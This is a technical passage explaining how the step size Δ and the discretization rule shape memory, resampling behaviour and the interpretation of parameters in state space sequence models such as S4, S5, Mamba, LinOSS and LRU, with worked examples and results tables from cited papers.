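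The rule holds only for matrices with a mean age of 1. An older HiPPO variant, LagT, turned out to weight the whole past equally, so it has no finite mean age. On a permuted image task with 784 positions, most HiPPO variants did best with Δ near 1/784, while LagT did better with values up to 1.

Gu and colleagues tested the rule with a delay task, in which the model has to reproduce a noise signal 1,000 steps late. They used S4-FouT, a variant of S4 whose state stores a sliding window of the last 2/Δ samples as a Fourier series. By the rule, Δ should therefore be 0.002 for this task. A model that learns nothing has an error of about 0.43.

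| Initial Δ | Window in samples | Error, A and B frozen | Error, A and B trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4,000 | 0.289 | 0.283 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.147 | 0.141 |
| 0.002 | 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.008 |
| 0.004 | 500 | 0.423 | 0.126 |
| 0.008 | 250 | 0.433 | 0.293 |

The predicted value performs best by a wide margin. (A second table in the paper gives 0.030 for the frozen model at this setting, which doesn't change the ranking.) In the row for Δ = 0.004, the initial window is too short for the task and the frozen model performs at chance, but training A and B lowers the error to 0.126. The trained layer must therefore reach further back than its initial window. So 1/Δ is a good guide to memory length at the start of training but a less certain one afterwards, because A has changed too. For a trained layer, the log-decay per step ΔA is a safer guide.

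The initial range of Δ also has to suit the task. In Path-X, the longest task in the Long Range Arena, the model must classify whether a dashed line connects two points in an image presented as a sequence of 16,384 pixels. For this task, Gu and colleagues lowered the smallest initial Δ to about 0.0001, which gives a mean age of 10,000 pixels. The model could also solve the task with even smaller values, but not reliably, and it did best when the initial range also included much larger values.

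### What should happen at half the sampling rate

The first section's prediction that denser sampling calls for a shorter step also implies that sparser sampling calls for a longer one. If a recording has half as many samples per second as the training data, doubling every Δ should preserve the layer's behavior without retraining, provided that the layer approximates a continuous system and its input samples a continuous signal. The learned Δ need not be in seconds, since only the ratio of the two sampling rates matters.

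In the first section's worked example, where Δ was 0.1, the input 1, 1, 0, 0 produced the states 0.095, 0.181, 0.164 and 0.148. Sampled at half the rate, the same input is 1, 0. Doubling Δ to 0.2 gives Ā = 0.819 and B̄ = 0.181, and the states are 0.181 and 0.148, exactly the second and fourth of the original values.

The discrete recurrence leads to the same result without any mention of A or Δ. Feed each remaining sample to the old recurrence twice:

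h_(t+2) = Ā² h_t + (Ā + I) B̄ x

Under the zero-order hold, doubling Δ produces exactly these two factors, Ā² and (Ā + I) B̄. Anyone who knows only Ā and B̄ can therefore adapt a trained layer to 1/k of its original sampling rate, for any whole number k. This weakens the argument that success at a lower rate favors the continuous description, because that success depends on treating samples as stretches of time, which either set of parameters can express.

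Doubling the sampling rate requires half a step of the recurrence, which means taking a square root of Ā. For a real component, the natural choice is the positive root. For an oscillating component, either root is possible, and the continuous parameters determine which one to use. Irregular gaps between samples also require A and Δ if they are not multiples of the old step.

### Speech at half the rate

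Smith and colleagues tested the prediction on Speech Commands, a dataset of one-second recordings of a speaker saying one of 35 words. They trained S5 at 16 kHz, then dropped every second sample from the test recordings and doubled Δ, without further training. Their table gives accuracies in percent and also includes earlier results for S4, S4D and convolutional networks. Guessing would give about 3%.

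| Model | 16 kHz | 8 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 95.51 | 7.26 |
| XResNet-50 | 83.01 | 7.72 |
| S4 | 96.08 | 91.32 |
| S4D | 95.83 | 91.08 |
| S5 | 96.52 | 94.53 |

The prediction holds well for S5, which loses 2 percentage points of accuracy, and fairly well for S4 and S4D, which lose nearly 5. But that drop more than doubles S4's error rate, from 3.9 to 8.7 percent.

S4's bilinear rule is probably not the main cause of its larger loss, because S4D uses the zero-order hold and loses just as much. Doubling Δ under the bilinear rule does differ from taking two old steps. The fast component from the previous section turns 115 degrees per step under this rule instead of 180. Two old steps would turn it 230 degrees, but one doubled step turns it 145 degrees.

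The convolutional networks are a weak comparison because they have no Δ to adjust, so their 8 kHz input is effectively speech at double speed. A better control would be S5 at 8 kHz with its original step sizes. It would probably do badly too, since its kernels would cover twice as much time as in training, but the table doesn't include this test. The table therefore shows that S5 with a doubled Δ tolerates the lower rate, but not how much of that tolerance comes from the doubling.

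### Irregular gaps

In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues gave S5 50 noisy images of a swinging pendulum, drawn at irregular moments from a simulation of 100 time steps, and had it predict the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle. The recorded time gap before each image sets the step. Soydan and colleagues describe this gap as multiplying each state component's learned timescale, so the network still learns how fast to forget per unit of time.

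This experiment is more informative than the speech test because it includes two more versions of the model. One treats every gap as 1. The other also has a constant step but receives the gap as an additional input. The table gives the mean squared error in thousandths, with the standard deviation over twenty runs.

| Version of S5 | Error |
|---|---|
| Gap sets the step size | 3.41 (0.27) |
| Gap is an extra input | 4.13 (0.43) |
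| Gap ignored | 6.68 (0.38) |

Ignoring the elapsed time nearly doubles the error, but the version that only receives the gap as a number removes almost four-fifths of that extra error. The network can largely learn from data how to use the gap, and building the gap into the step size adds a smaller advantage. Every gap here is also a whole number of simulation steps, so a recurrence that repeats its update once per step could reproduce the same states.

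The advantage should grow when the test gaps lie outside the training range, because the formula for Ā applies to any gap. In a simulation of fading lights, Soydan and colleagues varied the time between observations beyond the range used in training. S5's learned decay rates stayed constant, while those of a Mamba-like model drifted. However, S5 fitted the task poorly at every gap, because the task required the decay rate to depend on a light's location, which is not possible in a time-invariant layer.

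### Event cameras at up to ten times the rate

*State Space Models for Event Cameras* (Zubić, Gehrig and Scaramuzza, 2024) presents the most demanding of these tests. An event camera has no fixed frame rate. Each pixel records a change in brightness when it happens, with microsecond resolution, and software then groups the events into time windows. Zubić and colleagues trained object detectors on 50-millisecond windows (20 Hz) and ran them on windows as short as 5 milliseconds (200 Hz). In their model, attention and convolution layers process each window, and an SSM carries information from one window to the next. They reduced the SSM's step size in proportion to the window length.

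The baseline, RVT, has a similar design but uses a conventional recurrent network (an LSTM) instead of the SSM, so it has no step size to rescale. The scores are mean average precision, from 0 to 100, on two driving datasets.

| Model and dataset | 20 Hz | 40 Hz | 80 Hz | 100 Hz | 200 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT, Gen1 | 47.2 | 35.1 | 22.0 | 18.6 | 8.4 |
| S5, Gen1 | 47.7 | 46.4 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 39.8 |
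| RVT, 1 Mpx | 47.4 | 42.5 | 33.2 | 30.3 | 18.2 |
| S5, 1 Mpx | 47.8 | 46.5 | 46.1 | 45.8 | 39.7 |

S5 loses 3.8 points on average across the higher rates and both datasets, while RVT loses 21.3. S5 loses little more than one point at double the rate but about eight at ten times the rate, so the transfer is good but far from exact.

The comparison with RVT probably overstates the contribution of the step size, because the S5 model depends less on its memory, so running that memory at the wrong speed may do less harm. In a separate ablation on Gen1, Zubić and colleagues reset the recurrent state at every time step. At 20 Hz, the S5 model's score fell from 48.5 to 43.7, while RVT's fell from 49.5 to 33.9. As in the speech test, a control is missing, in this case the same S5 model run at 200 Hz with its original Δ.

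### Why the transfer is imperfect

Some of the loss follows from sampling itself. A sampled signal can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, the Nyquist limit. Higher frequencies reappear as lower ones (aliasing). At 16 kHz, tones of 3 kHz and 5 kHz are distinct. Dropping every second sample leaves the same series of numbers for both, up to a shift in phase, so no value of Δ can separate them.

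In the one-number example, aliasing can more than double the final state. For the input 1, 0, 1, 0, which alternates as fast as the sampling rate allows, the final state at the original rate is 0.157. Dropping every second sample leaves 1, 1, and with a doubled Δ the final state is 0.330. Averaging neighboring samples instead gives the input 0.5, 0.5 and a final state of 0.165. Averaging is a crude low-pass filter, which removes fast changes before they can alias. Smith and colleagues applied no filter (they call their method "naive decimation"), so part of the loss at 8 kHz may come from how they prepared the recordings.

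At a higher sampling rate, the problem comes from the layer itself. Suppose a component turns 350 degrees per training sample. At the sample positions, this looks the same as turning 10 degrees backward, and training can shape only what happens at those positions. If we halve the step, the component turns 175 degrees forward per sample instead of 5 degrees backward, so the rescaled layer behaves in a way that training never corrected.

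Zubić and colleagues used two remedies against this. The first is a mask that sets the output weight C to zero for every component that turns more than 90 degrees per training sample, half the theoretical limit. The second adds a penalty to the training loss for any response above a chosen frequency. The two work about equally well, with average drops of 4.30 and 4.23 points for the larger S5 model on the Gen1 validation set. The mask does not lower the score at 20 Hz, which is 48.5 with it and 48.3 without it. They call such a mask crucial and refer to ablations in which accuracy fell by as much as 20 percent without one. Their own comparison across frequencies uses one of the remedies in every SSM run, so how much the remedies help with event cameras is unknown.

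Changing Δ does not adjust the layers around the SSM, so they also add errors. A convolution across four neighboring samples would cover twice as much time at half the sampling rate. The S5 speech network avoids this problem because its other layers process one position at a time and a final layer averages over all positions. But its activation functions are nonlinear, and a nonlinear function of a 3 kHz tone generally contains a 6 kHz overtone. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, the next layer receives this overtone intact, but at 8 kHz it appears as a 2 kHz tone. Filtering the recordings beforehand would not prevent this, because the overtone arises inside the network.

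In the event-camera model, the input to these other layers also changes. At 200 Hz a window contains roughly a tenth of the events it contained in training, and the attention and convolution layers have to recognize cars from this sparser input before the SSM receives anything. Even a perfectly rescaled SSM could not correct the errors this causes. The scores at 200 Hz combine these errors with any error in the SSM, so they don't measure how closely the SSM follows its differential equation.

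### Changing the solver after training

A stricter test, from work on neural ordinary differential equations, keeps the data fixed and changes only the numerical method. In these models, a network learns the rate of change of a state, and a separate solver uses that rate to compute a trajectory. After training, one can replace the solver or shorten its step. If the network has learned a differential equation, a shorter step should barely change the result. If the result gets much worse, the network has learned an update that works for one step size.

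*Learning continuous models for continuous physics* (2022) applies this idea as a "convergence test" to systems such as a harmonic oscillator. With forward Euler, the error is small at the training step but rises sharply at slightly longer or shorter steps. With the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, the error settles to a fixed value as the step shrinks. *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020) also reports that Euler's error dips sharply at the training step, and finds that networks trained with the midpoint or Runge-Kutta method keep working under other solvers, while Euler-trained networks do not. *ResNet After All?* (2020) studies classification and reports that when the training step is too coarse, the computed trajectories cross, which the solutions of such a differential equation cannot do.

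A linear example shows where the dip comes from. Suppose the true system is h' = -h, observed once per unit of time, so that the state shrinks to 0.368 of its value between observations. A model h' = ah trained with forward Euler must satisfy 1 + a = 0.368, so it learns a = -0.632. With two half steps, however, its state shrinks only to 0.468, and with very fine steps to 0.531. A Runge-Kutta model learns a = -1.02 and reaches 0.360 with very fine steps, close to the true value. Both models fit the observations perfectly at the training step, but the Euler model's a is a poor estimate of the system's true coefficient, -1.

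*Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) proves that, for neural differential equations with sufficiently smooth activation functions, any step size below a certain threshold keeps the trajectory error within a prescribed bound. The threshold depends on the order of the solver, and the result does not cover steps above it.

The solver test provides almost no information about S4D and S5, because every such layer passes it under the zero-order hold, even an untrained one. Two half steps with the same input give exactly the same state as one full step, whatever the values of A and Δ. Resampling the data is a more informative test for these models because they can fail it.

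S4 could fail the solver test because of the bilinear rule. Its fast component turns 115 degrees in one training step, 153 degrees in two half steps and 180 degrees under the exact solution. One should therefore check the angle per step of the components that matter before treating the frequencies in a trained S4's A as those of the layer. This reading works when the angles are small, because the bilinear rule then agrees with the exact solution, but when they are large the frequencies have to be computed from Ā.

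## Which continuous parameters the recurrence determines

Computing a frequency from Ā requires inverting a discretization rule. A, B and Δ determine exactly one Ā and one B̄, but a given recurrence usually corresponds to many sets of continuous parameters, which can differ in decay rates, frequencies and step size. A statement about A or Δ alone therefore describes the trained layer only if it holds for all of these sets, or if something besides the recurrence selects one.

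### Time units and rules

The simplest ambiguity is the unit of time. As the previous section noted, dividing Δ by a positive number c and multiplying A and B by c leaves the recurrence unchanged. In the worked example with Δ = 0.1, choosing c = 0.1 raises the time constant from 1 to 10, but it also raises Δ to 1, so the time constant is still ten steps.

The recurrence determines how many steps the memory lasts, but converting that number to time requires a convention for the duration of a step. For a recording with a known sampling rate, the rate gives that duration in seconds, whatever Δ the network has learned.

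Eigenvalues of A can be compared directly only between components that share a step size. An S4 channel has a single Δ, so if one of its components decays four times as fast as another, that ratio is the same for every choice of c. In S5 each component has its own Δ, so two entries of A can be compared only after multiplying each by its own step size.

The discretization rule adds another ambiguity. Suppose a one-number layer has Ā = 0.5, B̄ = 0.5 and Δ = 1. Each rule leads back to different continuous parameters:

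| Rule | A | B | Time constant | State kept if Δ doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order hold | -0.693 | 0.693 | 1.44 | 0.25 |
| Exponential-Euler | -0.693 | 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.25 |
| Bilinear | -0.667 | 0.667 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Backward Euler | -1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Forward Euler | -0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

All five rows reproduce the recurrence exactly at Δ = 1, but their time constants differ by up to a factor of two. If the step were doubled, each update would keep a third of the state under backward Euler and none of it under forward Euler.

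The code usually specifies which discretization rule a model uses, and this determines which continuous parameters are the stored ones. In a bilinear model such as S4, however, there are still two candidates for A. The stored value, -0.667 here, is the correct one for rerunning the layer under the same rule with a different Δ. The differential equation with A = -0.693 has an exact solution that passes through the layer's states, so this value gives the correct time constant.

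### Frequencies

Under any rule with Ā = exp(ΔA), adding 2π/Δ to a component's frequency adds one full turn per step and leaves Ā unchanged. (Under the zero-order hold, B has to change as well to keep B̄ the same.)

The initial values of S4D already contain such duplicates. At Δ = 0.1, the component with n = 5 turns 90 degrees per step, and the component with n = 15 turns 270 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees in the opposite direction. Complex components come in conjugate pairs that turn in opposite directions, so both pairs have the same two values of Ā. The channel then contains the same oscillation twice, although the pairs have different frequencies in A.

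Yue, Thunberg and Gonçalves (2016), in *Inverse Problems for Matrix Exponential in System Identification*, call this problem system aliasing. They want to recover A from measurements taken at a fixed interval. A is unique if every component makes less than half a turn per interval, so the interval must be shorter than π divided by the highest frequency. For the S4D starting values, the condition for component n is Δ < 1/n, and at Δ = 0.1 every component above n = 10 has a slower alias.

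The standard remedy for aliasing is to sample faster, which works for a machine or a living cell. But a trained layer has no states between its steps, so it cannot be sampled faster. As a fallback for systems with few direct connections, such as gene networks, Yue and colleagues also consider choosing the A with the fewest nonzero entries among all candidates up to a certain size. This does not help with a diagonal SSM either, because the aliases are diagonal in the same coordinates and so about equally sparse.

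In some models, the discrete recurrence determines ΔA uniquely. Under the bilinear rule, each Ā other than -1 comes from exactly one ΔA, so Ā and Δ together determine S4's stored frequencies. Mamba-1's default A is real, and *A multiple coupon collection process and its Markov embedding structure* (2024) cites a theorem that a real matrix with distinct, positive eigenvalues has exactly one real logarithm. Ā_t therefore determines the product Δ_t A for a Mamba-1 channel whose decay rates all differ.

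### State coordinates

We can also describe the state in new coordinates, h = Tg, where T is an invertible matrix. Then Ā becomes T^(-1) Ā T, B̄ becomes T^(-1) B̄ and C becomes CT, while every output stays the same, so someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot recover the original state components. In a diagonal model with distinct eigenvalues, they can recover each eigenvalue and the product of its input and output weights.

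A researcher with access to the weights knows the coordinates but must still decide how much meaning to give them. In a Mamba-1 channel with distinct decay rates, the only coordinate changes that keep Ā_t diagonal are rescaling and reordering the components. In a Mamba-2 head, all components share the decay α_t, and the matrix α_t I is the same in every coordinate system, so a mixture of two components could replace either of them without changing the matrix. An explanation that assigns a role to one component of a Mamba-2 head therefore needs evidence from B_t and C_t, because the decay does not distinguish that component from the others.

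If the coordinates may change from token to token, even oscillation depends on the description. With the exponential-Euler rule, Lahoti and colleagues write the complex-valued layer behind Mamba-3 as

h_t = exp(Δ_t A_t) R_t h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

where R_t turns each pair of state components by an angle Δ_t θ_t, with a separate θ_t for each pair. They then prove that a layer without R_t produces the same outputs if it rotates B_t and C_t by the accumulated angles instead. Mamba-3 uses this second form because it is cheaper. The state in this form only decays, so a researcher who recorded it would find no oscillation, even though the underlying equation has complex eigenvalues. Both descriptions are correct in their own coordinates.

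### Recurrences without a real differential equation

Some recurrences do not come from any real differential equation. If the recurrence is an exact sampling of h' = Ah + Bx, then Ā = exp(ΔA), so ΔA is a logarithm of Ā. Culver established in 1966 when a real matrix has a real logarithm. As *Powers, Roots, and Positivity* (2026) restates the theorem for invertible matrices, every Jordan block that belongs to a negative eigenvalue must occur an even number of times. (Jordan blocks are the pieces into which a suitable choice of coordinates splits a matrix. If the matrix is diagonalizable, each block is a single eigenvalue, and the condition is that every negative eigenvalue occurs an even number of times.)

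The recurrence h_t = -0.5 h_(t-1) + x_t fails this condition. With no input and a starting state of 1, its next states are -0.5, 0.25, -0.125 and so on. A real scalar differential equation with no input multiplies the state by exp(ΔA) over each step of length Δ. This factor is always positive, so the state never changes sign.

Two components that both have the eigenvalue -0.5 do have a real logarithm:

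ΔA = [ -0.693, 3.14 ; -3.14, -0.693 ]

Under this equation, the pair shrinks by half during each step while turning 180 degrees in a plane. A matrix with eigenvalues -0.5 and -0.3 again has no real logarithm, because neither eigenvalue is repeated. For the same reason, minus the identity matrix has a real logarithm in even dimensions but not in odd ones, as *What Is the Matrix Logarithm?* (2020) points out.

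According to *Powers, Roots, and Positivity*, an invertible real matrix has real roots of every whole-number order exactly when it has a real logarithm. This matters for resampling because running a layer at n times its sampling rate requires a real nth root of its recurrence matrix. For example, a layer that multiplies its state by -0.5 at each step could run at three times its sampling rate, since -0.5 has a real cube root (about -0.794), but not at twice the rate, since it has no real square root.

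The exponential rules cannot produce such a recurrence from a real A, but the bilinear rule can, as in the earlier example with Ā = -1/3. Unless that value occurs a second time, the recurrence S4 computes is not the exact solution of any real differential equation, even though S4 derived it from a real and stable one. A model that learns Ā directly can also reach negative values, which tasks such as parity require.

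A transition matrix with a zero eigenvalue has no logarithm, not even a complex one. The short convolution in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 has such a matrix. If the convolution is four positions wide, we can write it as a recurrence whose state holds the last three inputs and shifts them by one place at each step. After three steps nothing of the initial state remains, whereas an exponential never reaches zero. These blocks therefore contain a linear operation with memory that no differential equation of this form describes, next to a state-space recurrence that does have such a description.

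### What a varying step size adds

When Δ_t changes from token to token, the layer produces many values of Ā from a single A, and this narrows down the possibilities. In Mamba-1, all components of a channel share Δ_t but have their own entries of A. Here are the fractions of the state that two such components keep at three different tokens:

| Δ_t | A = -1 | A = -4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.670 |
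| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.018 |

The fraction the faster component keeps is always the fourth power of the fraction the slower one keeps. If each component had an independent gate, this fixed relation would not exist. In a channel with 16 components, a single number per token accounts for all 16 decay factors, which are related by the ratios between the entries of A. These ratios do not depend on the time unit. Mamba's design guarantees that they are constant, so finding them constant in a trained model adds no information, but their values are informative because they come from training.

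The recurrence leaves the common scale c free, but the way Mamba computes Δ_t restricts rescaling. Mamba sets Δ_t to softplus(u_t) = ln(1 + e^(u_t)), where u_t is a linear function of the token's features plus a bias. For very negative u_t, softplus is almost e^(u_t), so lowering the bias by ln 2 = 0.693 approximately halves the step. For large u_t, softplus is almost u_t itself, so halving the step requires halving both the weights and the bias. No single adjustment halves the step exactly at every u_t. Lowering the bias by 0.693, for example, gives a step that is 0.5 percent above the desired half at u_t = -4, 17 percent above it at u_t = 0 and 58 percent above it at u_t = 3. A rescaled model with exactly the same outputs therefore exists mathematically, but usually not within the Mamba architecture. This restricts which models training can reach, but it doesn't make Δ_t a duration in any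 particular unit.

Several different step sizes can also resolve the frequency ambiguity if A is constant. Suppose a component turns 90 degrees at a token with Δ_t = 0.1. Its frequency could be 15.7, 78.5 or -47.1, among others. At another token with Δ_t = 0.15, a frequency of 15.7 gives a turn of 135 degrees, while the other two give -45 degrees. The nearest frequency to 15.7 that also fits both observations is 125.7 away, twice as far as with Δ_t = 0.1 alone. *Systems Aliasing in Dynamic Network Reconstruction* (2016) similarly uses samples at a second interval to test for aliasing.

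The second step must not be a multiple of the first, because its matrix would then be a power of Ā and add no information. This limits the check in *Tensor-based computation of the Koopman generator via operator logarithm* (2026), which compares estimates from pairs of observations at several time lags. If all lags are multiples of one interval, a component that turns 350 degrees per interval will appear to turn 10 degrees backward over one interval and 20 over two, so the estimates will agree on the wrong frequency.

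Mamba-2's recurrence determines much less about the continuous parameters. Each head has only one A, so it contains no ratio of decay rates, and α_t determines only the product Δ_t A. We could set A = -1 in every head and rescale each head's Δ_t and B_t to compensate, without changing any value in the recurrence. However, heads share B_t, so comparing the input weights Δ_t B_t of two heads gives the ratio of their step sizes and, combined with their decays, the ratio of their A. This comparison works only if the state coordinates are fixed, because changing the unit of one head's state also changes its input weight.

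In Mamba-3, a varying Δ_t adds nothing, because the layer also computes A_t and θ_t from the token. The scale c can therefore differ at every token, as long as B_t and the mixing weight λ_t change to match.

### Memory that the matrix A does not show

All these ambiguities concern the way back from the recurrence. But even a researcher who has the true A and the correct Δ can misjudge a layer's memory by ignoring the rule. The clearest case is LinOSS, which Rusch and Rus (2024), in *Oscillatory State-Space Models*, built from harmonic oscillators:

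y'' = -Ay + Bu

Here y is the position of an oscillator, u is the input, and A is a diagonal matrix with no negative entries. Without input, an oscillator swings forever at angular frequency ω = √A. In terms of position and velocity, the eigenvalues of the continuous equation are ±iω, as *Oscillatory State-Space Models as Inductive Biases for Physics-Informed Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) notes for the same oscillators. Their real part is zero, so the effect of past inputs does not decay.

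Rusch and Rus discretize this equation in two ways. With z for the velocity, the implicit rule is

z_n = z_(n-1) + Δ(-A y_n + B u_n)

y_n = y_(n-1) + Δ z_n

The implicit-explicit rule differs in a single place, where it uses the old position y_(n-1) instead of y_n in the first line. Under the implicit rule, the eigenvalues of the recurrence have the absolute value 1/√(1 + Δ²ω²), so the state decays. Under the implicit-explicit rule, the absolute value is exactly 1. (Rusch and Rus claim this for every non-negative A, but their matrix gives it only up to Δω = 2. At Δω = 2.1, one eigenvalue is -1.88 and the state explodes. Their starting values, with Δ = 1 and A between 0 and 1, are well below this limit.)

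For Δω = 0.1, each implicit step multiplies the amplitude by 1/√1.01 = 0.995. After 1,000 steps, the amplitude is 1.01^(-500) = 0.007 of its initial value. The time constant is 201 steps, a little more than three periods of 63 steps each. Under the implicit-explicit rule, the same oscillator still oscillates at full amplitude after 1,000 steps.

How fast the implicit layer forgets also depends on the step size, even over the same continuous time. An oscillator with ω = 1 keeps 0.7 percent of its amplitude over 100 units of time with Δ = 0.1, and 61 percent with Δ = 0.01. The decay rate is roughly Δω²/2 per unit of time, so fast oscillators decay much faster than slow ones. The logarithm of the implicit recurrence gives the equation of a damped oscillator with the correct time constant, which differs from the equation in the model's definition.

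The difference shows up in trained models. When Rusch and Rus trained both versions to predict undamped oscillations, the implicit-explicit version's error stayed constant over time, while the implicit version's grew to more than eight times that size. Forgetting can be useful on real data, where the implicit version averaged 67.8 percent accuracy across six classification datasets, compared with 65.0 for the implicit-explicit version. Nearly all of that advantage comes from one dataset of worm movements, on which the implicit version reached 95.0 percent and the implicit-explicit version 80.0. On weather forecasts, the implicit-explicit version had the lower error, 0.508 compared with 0.528.

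Boyer, Rusch and Rus (2025), in *Learning to Dissipate Energy in Oscillatory State-Space Models*, made the forgetting a parameter of its own. Their model, D-LinOSS, adds a learned damping G to each oscillator:

y'' = -Ay - Gy' + Bu

It runs under a version of the implicit-explicit rule, and the absolute value of an oscillating eigenvalue is 1/√(1 + ΔG). Setting G = ΔA reproduces the eigenvalues of the old implicit model exactly. The implicit rule therefore amounts to a damping term that the equation omits, and for ω = 1 and Δ = 0.1 its size is G = 0.1. (Readers who compare the papers should know that Boyer and colleagues print the eigenvalue formulas of the two older models with their labels exchanged.)

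The older models tie frequency and damping together, so their eigenvalues lie on a curve. Boyer and colleagues prove that D-LinOSS can reach every eigenvalue inside the unit circle. They also prove that, for a given Δ, each eigenvalue corresponds to exactly one pair of G and A, so the stored parameters have no frequency ambiguity.

One experiment tested whether the extra freedom matters by training all three models to imitate a system with the single eigenvalue 0.8. D-LinOSS can match this value with ΔG = 0.5625 and Δω = 0.25, but the older models cannot. The root mean squared error was 0.00008 for D-LinOSS, 0.0008 for the implicit model and 0.00245 for the implicit-explicit one. All three errors are small because the older models can combine several oscillators into a good approximation. On the six classification datasets, D-LinOSS averaged 68.0 percent, only 0.2 points above the implicit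 LinOSS. Its clearer practical benefit is that users no longer have to try both the implicit and implicit-explicit rules.

The gain is larger for interpretation. G and Δ together determine how fast an oscillating component decays in D-LinOSS. In the original LinOSS, that rate depends on the choice of discretization rule, which is not among the trained weights.

### Fitting equations to recorded states

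In a single SSM layer, the weights and the input determine Ā_t, so there is no need to estimate it. Fitting becomes useful for larger objects, such as the joint state of several layers or a low-dimensional summary of that state. A researcher can fit either a differential equation or a map from the current state to the next.

Estimating a discrete map requires fewer assumptions. For a linear system without input, least squares on pairs of successive states estimates Ā directly. For nonlinear systems, a common approach computes a set of functions of the state, then fits a matrix that advances all of them by one step. This matrix approximates the Koopman operator, which describes a nonlinear system by a linear rule on such functions.

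One way to get a differential equation is to take the logarithm of the fitted matrix and divide by the time step, but this has all the problems of logarithms. *Linear identification of nonlinear systems* (2016), which introduces such a method, warns that it might fail if the fitted matrix has negative real eigenvalues. Estimation error alone can produce them, since an error of −0.02 makes a component with a true Ā of 0.018 negative. Fast-forgetting components are therefore the most likely to break the method, although the fitted map itself remains usable. Frequency ambiguity also affects nonlinear systems, and *A Sampling Theorem for Exact Identification of Continuous-time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2022) derives a critical sampling period above which the equation is no longer unique.

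Another approach is to estimate rates of change and fit the equation to them. *Data-driven approximation of the Koopman generator* (2019) compares the two approaches and concludes that fitting to derivatives is generally more accurate when the exact derivatives are known. If the derivatives are estimated from differences between successive states, the accuracy depends on the step size and the type of difference. A trained SSM has no exact derivatives. For Ā = 0.5 and Δ = 1, the simple difference (h_t - h_(t-1))/Δ gives a rate of -0.5, the forward Euler value, instead of the logarithm's -0.693. The logarithm is the better choice here if it exists.

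Estimating B also requires an assumption about the input during a step. *Consistent identification of continuous-time systems under multisine input signal excitation* (2020) reports simulations with 2,000 measurements at irregular intervals. As the longest interval grew from 0.1 to 0.6, an estimator with the correct assumption stayed accurate, while the standard estimator got steadily worse. In a trained SSM layer, the discretization rule takes the place of this assumption, so a fit to the states of a Mamba-1 layer should use the exponential-Euler rule.

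A discrete map is better for studying what a network does at the step size it was trained with, and it is the only choice if the fitted matrix has no real logarithm. A differential equation is worth the extra assumptions when the question involves other step sizes, such as a new sampling rate or irregular gaps, or when one set of rates could explain the decay at many different tokens.

In a selective model, either kind of fit needs Δ_t as data. Suppose a component has A = -1, with Δ_t = 0.1 at half of the tokens and Δ_t = 1 at the rest. The component keeps 0.905 of its state when the step is 0.1 and 0.368 when it is 1. A single fitted map would give a value in between, perhaps 0.64, which is wrong for every token. Dividing ln(0.64) by the mean step of 0.55 gives about -0.8, so this doesn't recover A either.

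Estimating Δ_t along with A does not work for a single component. For any fraction between 0 and 1 that the component keeps at a token, some Δ_t reproduces it exactly with A = -1, so the equation would fit any sequence of decays. If the researcher instead reads Δ_t from the network, they can fit A on some tokens and check whether the same value predicts the decay at others.

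## Whether the continuous form limits or helps the model

If one recurrence corresponds to many differential equations, a designer could leave out the equation and let training find the recurrence directly. Gu and Dao remark that such models "may be easier to reason about". They also list independence from the sampling rate and a properly normalized state as advantages of discretization. A model without Δ has to get these properties another way.

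### A recurrence without a step size

Orvieto, Smith and colleagues built such a model in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023). They replaced each SSM in an S4-style network with an ordinary recurrent layer, then changed that layer step by step until it performed about as well as S4. They call the result the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU). The table gives accuracy in percent on four tasks from the Long Range Arena, averaged over three runs. In ListOps, the model must compute the value of a nested list of operations, and Pathfinder is a smaller version of Path-X.

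| Recurrent layer | Images | ListOps | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear (tanh), dense matrix | 69.9 | 43.9 | chance | chance |
| Linear, dense matrix | 72.2 | 50.4 | chance | chance |
| Linear, complex diagonal matrix | 86.5 | 58.8 | chance | chance |
| Same, in exponential form | 85.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 | chance |
| Same, with guaranteed stability | 87.2 | 59.4 | 93.5 | chance |
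| Same, starting close to the unit circle | 88.1 | 59.4 | 94.4 | chance |
| Same, with input normalization (LRU) | 89.0 | 60.2 | 95.1 | 94.2 |
| S4D, retrained for comparison | 91.5 | 60.2 | 94.2 | 97.5 |
| S5, retrained for comparison | 88.8 | 58.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 |

On the benchmark's two text tasks, every version, including the tanh network, scored between 86 and 91 percent, so the continuous form gave no visible advantage there.

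The third row is surprising because a diagonal complex matrix can compute essentially the same functions as a dense one. Orvieto and colleagues also matched the starting eigenvalues, which were spread evenly inside the unit circle in both cases, yet accuracy on images still rose by 14 points. Rewriting the same function with different parameters (reparameterization) can evidently make it much easier to train.

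The exponential form is another reparameterization. Instead of the real and imaginary parts of each eigenvalue λ of Ā, the layer learns v and θ in

λ = exp(-exp(v) + iθ).

The inner exponential, which the table adds as a separate step, keeps |λ| below 1 and gives the optimizer a suitable scale. If training adjusts |λ| directly, a component with |λ| = 0.999 has a time constant of about 1,000 steps, and adding 0.0005 to |λ| doubles it, while adding 0.002 makes the state grow without limit. With the inner exponential, the time constant is exp(-v), so lowering v by 0.1 lengthens it by 10.5 percent, whether it is ten steps or ten thousand. The form also separates decay from rotation, which Orvieto and colleagues argue helps Adam, the optimizer they used, because Adam scales its update for each parameter separately.

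They found the same exponential in the zero-order hold but do not attribute its benefit to accurate integration, since the LRU has no equation to integrate. This argument is convincing about accuracy. But the LRU is weaker evidence against the continuous parameters than it might seem, because its exponent, -exp(v) + iθ, is a logarithm of λ, just as ΔA is a logarithm of Ā in S4D. So the LRU drops Δ as a separate number but keeps the log-decay per step. It could even handle a new sampling rate, since doubling the exponent gives the decay for two steps. The version in the third row learns Ā most directly, and it stays at chance on Pathfinder.

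Orvieto and colleagues credit Gupta, Mehta and Berant with a similar observation. In 2022, Gupta and colleagues pointed out that diagonal SSMs and linear recurrent networks can represent the same functions after discretization. Their model, DLR, absorbs Δ into A.

### What takes over the work of Δ

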